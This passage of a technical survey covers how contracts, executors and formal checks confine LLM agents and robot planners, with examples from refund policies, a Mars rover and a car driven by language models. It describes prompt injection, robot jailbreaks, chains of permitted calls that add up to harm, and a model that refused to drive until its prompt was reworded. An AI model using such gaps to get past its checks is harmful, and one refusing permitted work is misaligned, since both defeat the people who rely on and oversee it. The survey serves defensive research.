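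Customers write the policies in Cedar, an open-source language for access rules. Conditions can refer to the tool's arguments and the user's login details. A sample policy in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* permits a refund only if the user's name is John and the amount is below $500. Such a rule applies to each request separately, so ten refunds of $499 would all pass, for a total of $4,990. Limiting the total, as Dala's executor limited total power, would require another component to track the amount refunded.

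Amazon's engineers have proved properties of a model of Cedar. They wrote the model in Lean, a language for programs and machine-checked proofs, and proved, for example, that it denies any request that no policy permits, and that a policy that forbids a request overrides any that permit it. The production code is a separate program, written in Rust. The engineers send large numbers of random policies and requests to both programs and compare the answers. This is good evidence that the two agree, but it does not prove that the production code has the same properties.

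These proofs cover the program that makes the decision. They don't cover the tools, so a faulty tool can still pay $4,000 after Cedar correctly permits a refund of $400. They also don't cover the step in which AWS automatically converts a customer's plain-language rule into Cedar. If the customer means a limit of $500 in total and the conversion produces a limit of $500 per refund, Cedar will enforce the per-refund limit exactly as written.

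### A proof attached to every call

A system like Cedar has to decide every request by itself, which restricts customers to rules that a program can settle quickly. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) instead requires the agent to supply, with each tool call, a machine-checkable proof that the call keeps to the contract. The executor works out the exact statement to prove, checks the proof, and runs the tool only if the proof is valid. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, so the trusted program can stay small.

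In one example, a travel agency's agent may commit at most 2,000 euros of a family's money, including fees, and may book only hotels with a rating of at least 7. The agent tries to book a partner hotel that pays the agency commission but has no rating yet. It would have to prove that the booking meets these limits. That statement is false, so no valid proof exists, and the executor refuses the booking without having to detect the agency's motive.

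Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract holds for every agent, including a hostile one, without assuming anything about the agent's behavior. Their proof does assume, among other things, that the agent can interact with the world only through the contract's tools and that the descriptions of those tools are accurate. Of the systems here, theirs comes closest to the confinement claim.

### Free text, and text written by strangers

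Requests to the Dala rover consisted of numbers and names, which an executor can check against a limit or a list. An email tool also takes a message of any length. A contract can restrict who receives the email, but no simple test can determine whether the message reveals a patient's diagnosis.

Some systems leave such questions to another model. In the travel contract, a model with a fixed prompt rates the hotels, and both parties agree to accept its ratings. The proof guarantees that the agent books only hotels with a high enough rating, but these may not be good hotels. Classmethod's *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies* describes a similar option at Amazon's gateway. A content filter returns a score between 0 and 1, and the policy compares it exactly with a threshold, though nobody has proved that the score is right.

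Tool results can also contain free text, possibly written by strangers. An email or web page can include instructions that the model follows as if they came from its user, an attack called prompt injection. A rover's laser scanner can return a wrong distance, but it can't give the planner instructions. In theory, the confinement claim covers prompt injection, because it applies to any planner, including a model that obeys an attacker. But whether a call is right can depend on who wanted it. If the executor permits emails to any address, an attacker may be able to make the model send email to an address the user never intended.

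An executor can respond by tracking where each value came from. In one test, ContrAgent blocked a call with side effects if its target, such as a recipient's address, had appeared in a tool result but was neither mentioned by the user nor among the targets that the task legitimately required. On recorded runs of GPT-4o, this reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 47.7% to 11.1%. Xiao and colleagues took the legitimate targets partly from the benchmark's own reference solutions, which a real deployment would not have. Across 22 models, 82% of the attacks that got through involved no malicious tool call; some, for instance, only changed the agent's answer to its user. The rest used values that were legitimate in themselves.

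CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, keeps hostile text away from the planner. One model, the planner, reads only the user's request and writes a program of tool calls. A second model, which has no tools, reads emails and web pages and extracts the values the program needs. An interpreter runs the program, records the origin of every value, and checks a policy before each call.

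Suppose a user asks for a report to be sent to the address in Bob's latest email. CaMeL fixes the steps before either of its models reads the email, so the email cannot add a step that deletes files. The email can still contain a false address, so CaMeL also needs the record of origins and the policy. Separating planning from reading works less well when the text is supposed to determine the steps, as when a user asks an agent to do whatever Bob's email requests.

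### Tools that can do almost anything

All of these checks depend on complete mediation, meaning that no action can bypass them. AWS's guarantee covers only traffic that goes through the gateway. An agent that has a password for the refund service and can connect to it directly can bypass the refund policy. A program can also run the check and ignore the result. In a browser agent that Weng and colleagues tested, the policy check refused a click in every run, but the code that performed the click never read the decision.

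General-purpose tools weaken mediation even when every call passes through the executor. Many agents have a shell, a tool that runs any command on a computer. A careful contract for the file deletion tool achieves little if the shell can also delete files. One of SOTERIA's formulas forbids a particular destructive command, but other commands have the same effect. A list of forbidden commands is never complete. The executor can check the request to run a program, but the program then acts without making further requests.

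The more reliable remedy is to restrict what the shell can reach. The operating system can run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment with its own files, no passwords and no network connection. Weng and colleagues call such a constraint capability-bound, because the agent lacks the means to break it. They found that only a quarter of the constraints that needed this kind of boundary had one. Inside a sandbox, the shell again has a contract that an executor can enforce, under which it may do anything to the sandbox's files but may not affect anything else. An agent that has to send its results out can use a separate tool with its own narrow contract.

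## Language models planning for robots

A rover drives in the physical world, so its actions can't be confined to a software sandbox. When a language model plans for a robot, the executor has to handle loose ground, momentum and people nearby as well as the model's requests. It may also have to act while the model generates its next request, because the robot can still be moving.

### Two drives on Mars

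In December 2025, Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, planned two drives for the Mars rover Perseverance, which NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) operates. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) reports that these were the first drives on another world planned by an AI. A signal takes about twenty minutes to reach the rover, so nobody on Earth can steer it directly. Human drivers normally study the terrain and mark a route with waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. At each waypoint, the rover starts a new set of instructions.

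For these drives, Claude used images from a camera orbiting Mars and data on slopes. It identified bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, and planned a route between them. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that Claude built the route from ten-metre segments, criticised and revised its own waypoints, and wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, a format from an earlier Mars mission. JPL ran the commands through a virtual replica of the rover and checked over 500,000 variables. Engineers reviewed the route and made small changes. Perseverance then drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December, using its own AutoNav system to avoid obstacles between waypoints.

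Claude's commands could reach the rover only through JPL's engineers, so the executor was partly human. Each check could catch different errors.

| Check | Could catch | Could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's review of its own route | waypoints too close to hazards visible from orbit | anything the orbital images do not show |
| simulation | commands the rover's software cannot run, wrong positions, hazards in the simulated terrain | hazards missing from the simulated terrain |
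| engineers' review | hazards visible in images from the ground | hazards that no camera had shown clearly |
| AutoNav | rocks in the rover's way | a bad route beyond its view, errors in the rover's position |

Anthropic describes one correction, which came from the engineers' review. Part of the route ran through a narrow corridor with sand ripples on either side. Images taken from the ground, which Claude had not received, showed the ripples more clearly, and the drivers divided the route more finely there. JPL writes that Claude used the same images and data as human planners, which doesn't fit this account. Anthropic's version is more specific, so it is probably more accurate on this point.

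Sand matters because an earlier rover, Spirit, drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never got out. If firm ground and soft sand look the same from orbit, even a very capable checker that receives only the orbital image has to treat them the same, so it either blocks a good route or approves a bad one. To catch this error, a checker needs information that the planner lacks. A second model reading the same images could catch a careless waypoint but not this error, and a simulation has the same limit if its terrain comes only from those images.

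AutoNav gets such information during the drive. In July 2023 it steered around a 35-centimetre rock, as JPL's *Perseverance AutoNav Avoids a Boulder* (2023) shows. The rover can look for hazards up to about 15 metres ahead, according to Futurism's *NASA Now Letting Mars Rover Drive Autonomously*. At its average speed of 2.7 centimetres per second during the two-and-a-half-hour drive on 10 December, it would take about nine minutes to travel that far. A rover that avoids rocks can still leave the approved route if its estimate of its position is wrong. *NASA's Perseverance rover now has its own 'GPS' on Mars* reports that uncertainty about position has limited Perseverance's driving distance more than obstacles have.

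Neither JPL nor Anthropic reports a formal proof of the whole system. They relied on simulation, human review and flight software that JPL had tested on Earth. JPL's *Autonomous Systems Help NASA's Perseverance Do More Science on Mars* describes how engineers put obstacles in front of a twin of the rover. These are good reasons to trust the two drives, but the drives are little evidence of how well Claude plans. Two successes in a row are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 78%, and these two came after experts had made corrections. The engineers estimate that using Claude will halve the time they spend on route planning. Shortening the review to save that time would be a mistake, because the reviewers had pictures of the sand that Claude did not.

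### Safety Chip and rules in temporal logic

Robots in homes and offices need a faster check than a team of engineers can provide. One option is to write the rules in linear temporal logic (LTL), a notation for statements about the order of events. LTL can express "always", "eventually" and "until". The formula *p* U *q* means that *p* stays true until *q* becomes true, and that *q* eventually does.

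Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Plug in the Safety Chip*, built an early filter of this kind for household robots. One of their examples is the rule "Don't pick up pie before putting fish in fridge", which becomes

¬grabbed(pie) U in(salmon, freezer)

A program turns the formula into an automaton, a small state machine that tracks the robot's actions. While the salmon is still out, grabbing the pie leads to a state from which the robot can never satisfy the rule, so the filter blocks that action. Once the salmon is in the freezer, the rule allows any action.

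The formula is slightly stricter than the English sentence. U requires the second event to happen, so the robot has to put the salmon away at some point, even if it never touches the pie. Yang and colleagues use a weaker operator without this requirement for similar rules elsewhere. Such differences are easy to miss, which is why Safety Chip includes a human expert. People state the rules in English, GPT-4 translates them into formulas, and the expert checks the formulas, which is easier than writing them.

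When the filter blocks an action, a language model explains the violation and the planner tries again. In one run, the robot had to deliver a book to a shelf. One rule required it to turn on the coffee machine before picking up the book, so the filter blocked the pickup until it had done so. Later the filter blocked the planner from declaring the task finished, because another rule required the robot to put the mail on the office table afterwards.

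The team tested 20 simulated household tasks with one to five rules each. One set of rules covered the order of visiting rooms, and the other also covered objects.

| Planner | No violation, rooms | No violation, objects | Task completed, rooms | Task completed, objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| without the rules | 38% | 30% | 90% | 94% |
| rules in its instructions | 56% | 56% | 100% | 100% |
| Safety Chip, unchecked formulas | 84% | 94% | 76% | 88% |
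| Safety Chip, checked formulas | 100% | 100% | 98% | 98% |

Like SOTERIA's perfect scores, the 100% figures mainly confirm that the filter works. The results with unchecked formulas are more informative, because they show that mistranslated rules let some violations through and made some tasks impossible to finish.

On a real four-legged robot with up to ten rules, Safety Chip again prevented every violation. A planner given the rules only in its instructions broke at least one rule in every run with more than five. These results depend on the filter having correct facts about the world, such as whether the salmon is in the freezer. In the simulated tests, the filter read these facts from the simulator.

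### RoboGuard and rules for unfamiliar places

A rule about a specific object, such as a pie, is useless in a building without that object. In *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) let the designer write general rules instead. Their system, RoboGuard, started with three: respect privacy, don't physically harm anyone, and avoid potentially hazardous areas.

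As the robot explores, it builds a map of places and objects. A separate language model reads the general rules and the map, reasons through them step by step, and writes LTL formulas for this place. If the map shows a person in region 2, for example, a formula might forbid the robot to go there. An automaton then checks the planner's plan against the formulas. If the plan breaks one, RoboGuard discards the plan and returns the safety formulas for the robot to follow.

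The model that writes the formulas never receives the user's instructions. This protects it from jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety training. Ravichandran and colleagues tried seven harmful tasks, such as blocking an emergency exit, in ten wordings and three kinds of environment. The most effective jailbreak made the unguarded planner produce unsafe plans in 92.3% of cases, and RoboGuard reduced this to 2.3%. When the attacker could also read RoboGuard's internal state and the map, the rate rose to 5.2%. The robot still completed every safe task. On a real wheeled robot, RoboGuard stopped all 35 jailbreaks, which had all worked without it.

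Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the plan RoboGuard returns always satisfies the generated formulas, whatever the planner proposes. This guarantee confines the planner only to what those formulas allow, and the remaining failures occurred because the formulas were wrong or missing. In some trials, for instance, the model generating the formulas had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon. Without that model's step-by-step reasoning, the success rate of attacks in one set of tests rose from 4.3% to 12.8%.

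The formulas also depend on the map. When the researchers told the robot to find and hit a person, the map was empty at first, so RoboGuard let the robot explore. RoboGuard added a rule to keep the robot away from the person only after the robot had found them. If the mapping software misses someone, no rule protects that person. A formula about regions also doesn't limit the robot's speed, and Ravichandran and colleagues say that LTL may be unsuitable when safety depends on how the robot moves.

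Zuzuárregui and Carpin (2026), in *As You Wish*, use language models instead of people to write the rules. A farmer describes a mission in ordinary language, such as measuring the temperature at the northernmost tree and then taking either a gas reading or a thermal image. One model writes the mission, and a second writes an LTL formula from the same description. A third model, from a different company, checks whether sample runs of the formula match the request. The model checker SPIN then compares the mission with the formula. The first two models share only the number of tasks beforehand, because sharing even trivial information made them less independent.

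This procedure can catch a mission that skips a measurement, although all three models may misread an ambiguous request in the same way. It does not confine the planner, because the formula describes what the farmer asked for. If the farmer asks for something dangerous, a mission that does it passes the check. The version of LTL used here also leaves out "always", so it cannot express a permanent prohibition.

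### A car that keeps moving while the model thinks

These filters rely on the robot being able to wait for a plan. *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) tested language models on a task where waiting is a disadvantage. In September 2026, the researchers let four models drive a real Toyota Corolla around a 127-metre course of cones in an empty car park. The models had three tools. One returned camera images and the car's speed and steering, one set the steering, speed and duration of a movement, and one stopped the car. The car continued with its current command while the model generated the next one, and braked when the command expired.

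| Model | Median delay before a movement command | Best result, share of course |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.9 s | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.4 s | 6% |
| Grok 4.6 | 12.5 s | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 22.2 s | 45% |

Astra finished on its second attempt, in a little over five minutes. The other models had three attempts each. The ranking is uncertain because each model had only one series of attempts, but delay wasn't the only difficulty. Sol was nearly as fast as Astra but never passed the first corner. Several attempts failed there because the model misjudged which side of a line of cones the lane was on.

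A safety driver with a foot over the brake ended all ten failed attempts. The software below the model limited the requested speed to 3.5 m/s and had an emergency cut-off, but it did not check for cones or kerbs.

During development, Astra often refused to drive at all. Telling it about the safety driver made it refuse earlier. Plainer tool messages and a prompt that did not emphasize that the car was real stopped the refusals. A refusal that depends so much on wording can't replace a check in the executor.

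### How planning delay enters the contract

In an early version, the models drew a path and the software followed it. During one test, the car moved 2.4 metres while the model was planning, and the software then rejected a valid turn because the car was no longer near the start of the path. Ramabadran and colleagues tried moving the path to the car's new position, but this only hid the delay. In the final version, a command takes effect when the software accepts it, and each observation includes the age of the image.

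Delay can make a sensible request unsafe. Before Astra's commands took effect, the car had typically driven about 4 metres since the camera took the last image the model received. On Grok's second attempt, the distance was 7.4 metres before its final command. Suppose a trusted program measures the clear distance *D* ahead in each image, and the car has driven a distance *s* since then. A new command with speed *v* and duration *T* is safe on a straight path if

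s + vT + v²/2b ≤ D

where *b* is the braking deceleration. With *D* = 10 m, *v* = 1 m/s and *b* = 2 m/s², a car that has driven 4 metres may continue for 5.75 seconds. After 7.4 metres, it may continue for only 2.35 seconds, which is less than the five-second minimum in DrivingBench, so an executor with this rule would have to refuse the command.

The rule uses distance because an old image may still be accurate if the car hasn't moved. Fable once acted on an image that was 55 seconds old, but the car had moved only 2.1 metres. In a car park with people in it, the contract would also have to limit the image's age, because someone walking at 1.4 m/s covers 31 metres in Fable's median delay of 22.2 seconds.

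DrivingBench had no such rule. Its limits allowed a command to drive at 3.5 m/s for 60 seconds, which would take the car 210 metres, further than the whole course. Once a command was running, only its expiry, the stop tool or the safety driver could stop the car. Refusing a new command wouldn't have stopped it, as with the rover driving towards a ledge. To reduce wasted turns, the software usually adjusted infeasible commands to fit the car's limits and refused only excessive speeds. That keeps the car moving, but the model has to check what the car actually did.

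On its third attempt, Sol requested 1 m/s but the car reached 2.8 m/s, because Toyota's acceleration control had built up too strong a command while the car was standing still. At *b* = 2 m/s², the higher speed increases the braking distance from 0.25 metres to almost 2 metres, so the contract has to limit the measured speed as well as the requested one.

If the executor measures the distance to obstacles itself throughout the drive, it can apply the ordinary stopping rule without the planner's image. A slow planner then delays the robot without making it less safe. AutoNav does this on Mars, where it checks the ground ahead during the drive, although the route comes from much older images.

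### Naming a skill or setting the steering

An executor can check more when a request names a task than when it only describes a movement.

| The planner outputs | Example | The executor can check | The request doesn't reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| a skill | "go to the rock" | whether the skill may start now, whether the rock is in a permitted area | whether this is the right rock |
| waypoints | a list of positions | slopes, known obstacles and boundaries along the path | why the robot should go there |
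| motion | "30% right at 1.2 m/s for 12 s" | speed, steering limits, distance to obstacles | where the planner intends to go |

The motion in the last row was Fable's final command. It was within DrivingBench's limits, but the turn was too gentle. The safety driver had to brake with the car facing a planted traffic island. An executor with a distance sensor could also have stopped the car, but it could not have determined from the command that the turn was supposed to follow the lane.

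Rules like the one about the pie also depend on the planner requesting skills by name. The filter can compare a request such as "grab pie" with the formula. But if the planner sends movements for each joint of an arm, another program has to recognise from camera images that the gripper is closing on a pie, and that program is usually a learned model that nobody has proved correct.

A formally verified skill, such as one written in ProSkill, also runs its own fast control loop, so the planner can take several seconds to choose the next step. But the robot can do only what engineers have written skills for.

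*OrbitTAMP* (Takubo, Gammelli and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to spacecraft that approach and inspect one another. An operator might ask a spacecraft to approach a target slowly, circle it for two orbits and then move away. The language model fills in only the parts of a form that the operator specified. Other programs choose the remaining steps from a graph of permitted manoeuvres, and the system accepts a mission only after calculating a trajectory that meets its physical and safety constraints. In numerical tests, the best models filled in the form exactly right for 98% of commands. For the other 2%, the system could calculate a safe trajectory for the wrong mission.

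Some systems use the model for a task between naming a skill and steering. *OWLS* (Ku, Tevere and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to score how easily a rover could cross the ground at each point of a camera image. A conventional planner turns the scores into a map of speeds and finds the fastest path. An executor can check that path against the map, but if the model scores soft sand as firm, the planner will send the rover across it. OWLS examines the surroundings only with the camera, so detecting the mistake would require another sensor or a test of the wheels' grip.

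Some models turn images and instructions directly into movements. As Liu and colleagues point out, such a model may not produce a separate plan or description of the world, which leaves a filter like RoboGuard nothing to check. Adding a plan does not necessarily help if a learned model also carries it out. *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (2026) examines robots in which one model chooses waypoints and another produces the movements. The second model also receives the camera images and the instruction, and may ignore the waypoints. Approving the waypoints therefore guarantees nothing about the motion, so the executor has to check the commands the second model sends to the motors.

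## What a correct executor still lets through

Even when an executor enforces its contract perfectly, every action passes through it, and all its assumptions about the world hold, the planner can still do harm with requests the contract permits. The executor can also block so many requests that the system is useless. More proofs about the executor would not fix either problem, because both come from what people wrote in the contract.

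### Fifty refunds of $100

A shop lets a language model issue refunds of up to $100 each. A customer persuades the model to issue fifty $100 refunds to one account. Every request passes because the limit applies only to single refunds, as in the sample Cedar policy, and the executor pays out $5,000.

The shop can add stricter rules, but each one leaves another way to pay out the same amount.

| Rule added | What the executor has to store | How the planner can still pay out $5,000 |
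|---|---|---|
| at most $100 per refund | nothing | 50 refunds to one account |
| at most $200 a day per account | a daily total for each account | $200 to each of 25 accounts |
| at most $200 a day per customer | a daily total for each customer, and a list of who owns each account | $200 a day to one customer for 25 days |
| at most $1,000 a day for the whole shop | one more daily total | $1,000 a day for five days |

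The first rule concerns only the current request, while the others depend on what happened earlier. If the executor restarts and loses its totals, the planner can use up every limit again. The last rule also affects honest customers, because once the shop has refunded $1,000, the executor refuses refunds to everyone else until the next day.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) analyses a similar rule, a daily cap *c* on transfers to each recipient. The executor keeps a counter for each recipient each day, and accepts a transfer of *v* only if the amount already sent plus *v* is at most *c*. A trusted clock has to supply the date. Programs can still analyse rules like this because the counters only go up. Ray proves that if rules can use two counters that also go down, no program can decide in general even whether a rule is trivial.

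These caps limit the loss but do not address the real fault, which is that the executor allows refunds for goods that nobody returned. A better rule would permit a refund only for an order that the customer paid for and sent back, and never for more than the price. The executor would then need a record of orders and returns that the planner cannot alter. *TraceGrant* (2026) describes a similar ledger that links each proposed action to an open obligation, evidence for its arguments, and the remaining budget.

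Realistic contracts soon become long. *Tether* (2026) uses one with 24 rules and many exceptions in its experiments, and warns that such policies are error-prone. It therefore has a language model either prove that no permitted sequence of actions breaks a stated property, or look for a sequence that does. This search could reveal the trick with 25 accounts before a planner used it, but only if someone thought to ask whether one customer could ever receive more than $200 a day.

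Harmful sequences also occur without an attacker. In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that could make disclosures that were each within the user's consent but together exceeded it, and it did so in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that checked only whether actions fitted the user's intent made no measurable difference, while one that considered the disclosures in combination eliminated these violations.

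### Rules that no monitor can enforce

Storing more history does not make every rule enforceable. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied mechanisms that watch a system's steps and halt it when it is about to break a policy. He proved that they can enforce only safety properties, for three reasons:

- The mechanism sees a single execution, so the policy has to judge each execution by itself.
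- The mechanism cannot see the future. If an execution has broken the policy so far, the mechanism has to stop it, even if later steps would have put things right.
- The mechanism has to act at some definite moment, so every forbidden execution must reveal its violation after a finite number of steps.

A monitor can't enforce every safety property. "Nobody waits more than ten seconds for the printer" is a safety property, but a monitor can't enforce it because it can't stop time from passing. It could enforce a limit of ten execution steps, because halting the system also stops the count.

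Task completion is a liveness property, so the result doesn't cover it. In Schneider's example, a customer pays for a service. A monitor can prevent the provider from doing anything else until it delivers the service, but the provider can still do nothing.

Many executors can do more than halt a system. Basin et al. (2012) describe work by Ligatti and others on monitors that can also insert and suppress actions. Such a monitor can ensure that a confirmation follows every payment by holding the payment back until the confirmation arrives. Ray shows that an executor that must decide on each payment immediately cannot do this. It can't undo a payment it has allowed, and if it refuses, it also blocks payments that would have been confirmed.

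Changing the order of events can help. In Ciliberto and colleagues' travel contract, the agency receives its fee only after its agent proves that the trip is booked and the visa granted. "No fee before completion" is a safety property, so the executor can enforce it. The rule protects the family's money and gives the agency a reason to finish, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone books the trip.

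### A leak that no single run reveals

Secrecy is outside Schneider's result for a different reason. Nobody can judge from one execution whether a system keeps a secret. Pandey and colleagues give the example of an assistant that may share when its user is free, but not why the user is busy. Suppose the user is free on Tuesday and Wednesday. The assistant offers Tuesday if Monday's appointment is an ordinary meeting, and Wednesday if it is a confidential job interview. Both offers are true and permitted, but someone who knows this pattern can infer the secret from the day offered.

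The rule that the assistant breaks compares two runs, *t* and *t′*:

if task(t) = task(t′) and free(t) = free(t′), then offer(t) = offer(t′)

Here *free* stands for the times when the user is free. A single run can't break this rule, because a run compared with itself always has the same offer. So a monitor that sees one run at a time and never raises a false alarm can't detect any of these leaks, however intelligent it is. In tests, nine language models approved almost every step of such a leak when they judged the actions one by one, but flagged it when they saw both runs together. None of the six guardrails that Pandey and colleagues surveyed compares runs.

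An executor can still prevent the leak by enforcing a stricter rule. One of Schneider's examples forbids a program from sending any message after it has read a file. Applied to the calendar, this rule would stop the assistant from proposing any time. A better solution is a calendar tool that returns only "free" or "busy". If no other tool reveals why a time is busy, the reason cannot influence the times the assistant proposes.

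### Refusing too much

An executor that refuses everything satisfies every rule about what the planner may not do, so Ray separates two requirements. An executor is sound if it lets no forbidden sequence through, and transparent if it never blocks or changes a sequence that complies.

A safety figure means little without a success figure beside it. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, recommends the safe success rate, which is the share of all tasks that an agent completes correctly and without a violation. An executor that refuses every task scores zero on this measure.

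Dantas and colleagues draw much of their concern about enforcement from *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), which tested two small language models on airline and retail tasks. Each model also checked its own proposed actions, following separate instructions. These checks intercepted up to 94% of forbidden actions, but the safe success rate stayed below 5% in most settings. The results do not support Dantas and colleagues' conclusion that enforcement reduces safe success, because the rate was between 0% and 2.6% without any checking and between 0% and 4.7% when the checker had the airline's or shop's rules.

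The checker was also far from a correct executor. After three rejections in a row, the system carried out the third proposal anyway. Many violations involved made-up identifiers. In one unchecked run, a customer hesitated to give personal details, so the model entered "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the tool accepted them. An ordinary program could have refused any identifier that didn't come from the customer or an earlier tool result.

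*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) used ordinary programs for its checks and found no drop in success.

| Tasks | Planner | Completed without checks | Completed with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| airline | GPT-4o | 36% | 48% |
| airline | GPT-5 | 68% | 70% |
| in-car assistant | GPT-5 | 59% | 72% |
| medical records | GPT-5 | 59% | 67% |

Chance could explain the two airline differences, but SOTERIA's monitor also raised success on most tasks. Hong and colleagues suggest that a refusal with a reason stops the model from finishing wrongly and lets it try a permitted alternative.

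Giving the planner a reason for each rejection works only if the planner uses it. In the experiments by Sah and colleagues, 28 runs were rejected three times in a row for the same reason. Only one of these runs succeeded, so allowing more retries would have achieved little. The versions with planning and checking also used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, the units of text that a model processes. After a few identical rejections, an executor should stop the loop and pass the task to a person.

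### Stopping halfway through a task

A series of correct decisions by the executor can still leave a customer worse off. Suppose an airline's agent may spend up to $500 per conversation, and a customer wants to switch to a flight that costs $450. The agent cancels the old ticket, buys an $80 lounge pass the customer has asked for, and then requests the new flight. The total would be $530, so the executor refuses, leaving the customer with a lounge pass but no flight.

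The same switch would have succeeded before the airline allowed its agent to buy lounge passes. *Agenra* (2026) points out that giving an agent more permissions can break a task that used to work, if an early call uses up authority that a later one needs. It provides a way to check whether an application's complete declared workflows still work after a change in permissions.

The executor can also set aside $450 for the new flight before it accepts the cancellation, and then refuse the lounge pass instead. Alternatively, the contract can require the agent to book the new flight before cancelling the old one. Both solutions require the executor to have a description of the whole task, because without one it can't distinguish the first step of a flight change from a simple cancellation. The same problem is more dangerous in robots, since stopping halfway can itself be unsafe.

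### Stronger planners and a fixed contract

A fixed contract permits the same harmful sequences of calls whichever planner is used, but a stronger planner may find more of them. If a contract permits 20 different calls, there are 3.2 million possible sequences of five calls and about 10 trillion of ten, before counting different arguments. The people who wrote the contract will have considered very few of these. A strong planner can search for a harmful sequence that a weak planner might find only by accident. It can also carry out longer sequences and predict effects that the contract's writers overlooked.

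When engineers replace the planner, the proof about the executor remains valid, so they may see no reason to test the system again. But any evidence that the planner avoids harmful sequences that the executor permits came from the old planner.

Some evidence suggests that a better model can make these failures less common. In tests by Hong and colleagues, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 reduced the share of airline tasks with a violation from 52% to 20%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every kind of failure that Pandey and colleagues tried to cause, although they stress that it was safe because it behaved well, not because a monitor caught anything.

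These results are encouraging for systems without an executor, but less so for systems with one, because Hong and colleagues counted violations of rules that a program can enforce, which a correct executor would have blocked. A correct executor still lets through harm that breaks no rule. A better planner will probably cause less of this harm by accident, but it can cause more if it has a bad goal or follows an attacker's instructions. A planner can also find a gap in the rules without malice, as GPT-5.4-mini did when it tried to help a customer by upgrading a ticket to business class in order to cancel it.

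### Narrower authority, budgets and human approval

The most reliable safeguard is to give the planner less authority, because even a capable planner can't use a tool it doesn't have. With five permitted calls instead of 20, a program can check all 3,125 sequences of five calls for a given set of arguments. The planner can then do fewer jobs, which is acceptable for an airline's refund agent but not for a general assistant, whose value lies in its range of tools.

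Budgets limit the harm from gaps that nobody has found. If the shop refunds at most $1,000 a day, a planner that discovers a new gap can still cost it at most $1,000 a day in refunds. A budget can also leave the planner more freedom than detailed rules would. Ciliberto and colleagues let their agent choose the number and size of its payments, as long as it proves that each one, including fees, stays within the total budget.

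A budget limits harm only if the harm can be counted and the executor counts every action that causes it. One email can reveal a patient's diagnosis, so a limit of ten emails a day gives little protection. A limit on refunds doesn't cap the loss if the planner can also grant store credit. A budget also has to be large enough for legitimate work, and a hostile planner can use all of it to do harm.

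Human approval can stop harm that no rule describes, but it is also the safeguard that a stronger planner can most easily weaken. Asking about every action defeats much of the purpose of delegation, as Ciliberto and colleagues note, so designers usually reserve approval for actions that nobody can undo. Even then, a person who sees refunds one at a time may approve all fifty, as the executor did, because each looks acceptable on its own, so the approver needs to see the running total as well as the current request.

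The executor should also write the question, because a more capable planner can make a harmful action sound more reasonable. Hong and colleagues take this precaution in one of their checks, where a program instead of the model asks the user to confirm a cancellation. Ray mentions approval by a person as a possible extension, but it would preserve the guarantee only if that person never approved a forbidden action, which is unrealistic, as the case of Uber's safety driver shows.

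### How much the written rules cover

These replies matter more because written rules do not yet cover most harm. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 sets of tests for the safety and security of agents, and found that 85% did not state any requirement precisely enough to verify. Most gave the agent no rules, and others used instructions such as not to do anything "unsafe", without defining the word. The few with general, verifiable rules were all for agents with a narrow job.

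Programs could enforce 93 (74%) of the 126 requirements examined for an airline agent, an in-car assistant and a medical records assistant. Nearly all of the 93 needed only simple checks, such as whether a ticket belongs to the person cancelling it. The enforceable share ranged from 94% for the in-car assistant to 60% for the medical records assistant, where language models had written the requirements because the original tests had none.

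The requirements that programs could not enforce concerned the agent's tone, invented information, the order of steps in a conversation, and judgements that need common sense. Designers can sometimes replace such a requirement with a cruder one that a program can check. For example, the airline's agent may offer compensation only if the customer explicitly asks for it. A program could block compensation until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation", but it would refuse a customer who writes "I want my money back".

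Even an enforceable requirement helps only if its formal version is correct. Dantas and colleagues call specification the field's bottleneck. In a test they cite, models translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal language. GPT-4o's translations were almost always grammatically valid, but only 24.8% had the right meaning, and the best specially trained model reached 34.2%. Current models are much stronger than GPT-4o, so these figures are probably out of date. Dantas and colleagues give this evidence their lowest certainty rating, as they do for seven of the nine main claims they assess.

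The 74% figure also counts only requirements that somebody thought of, so it doesn't measure the share of harm that rules can prevent. It gives a rule about fog lights the same weight as one about medication. The fifty refunds would not lower it, because the shop's only rule was enforceable. To measure how much harm rules can prevent, researchers would have to collect real incidents and work out how many an existing rule would have stopped.
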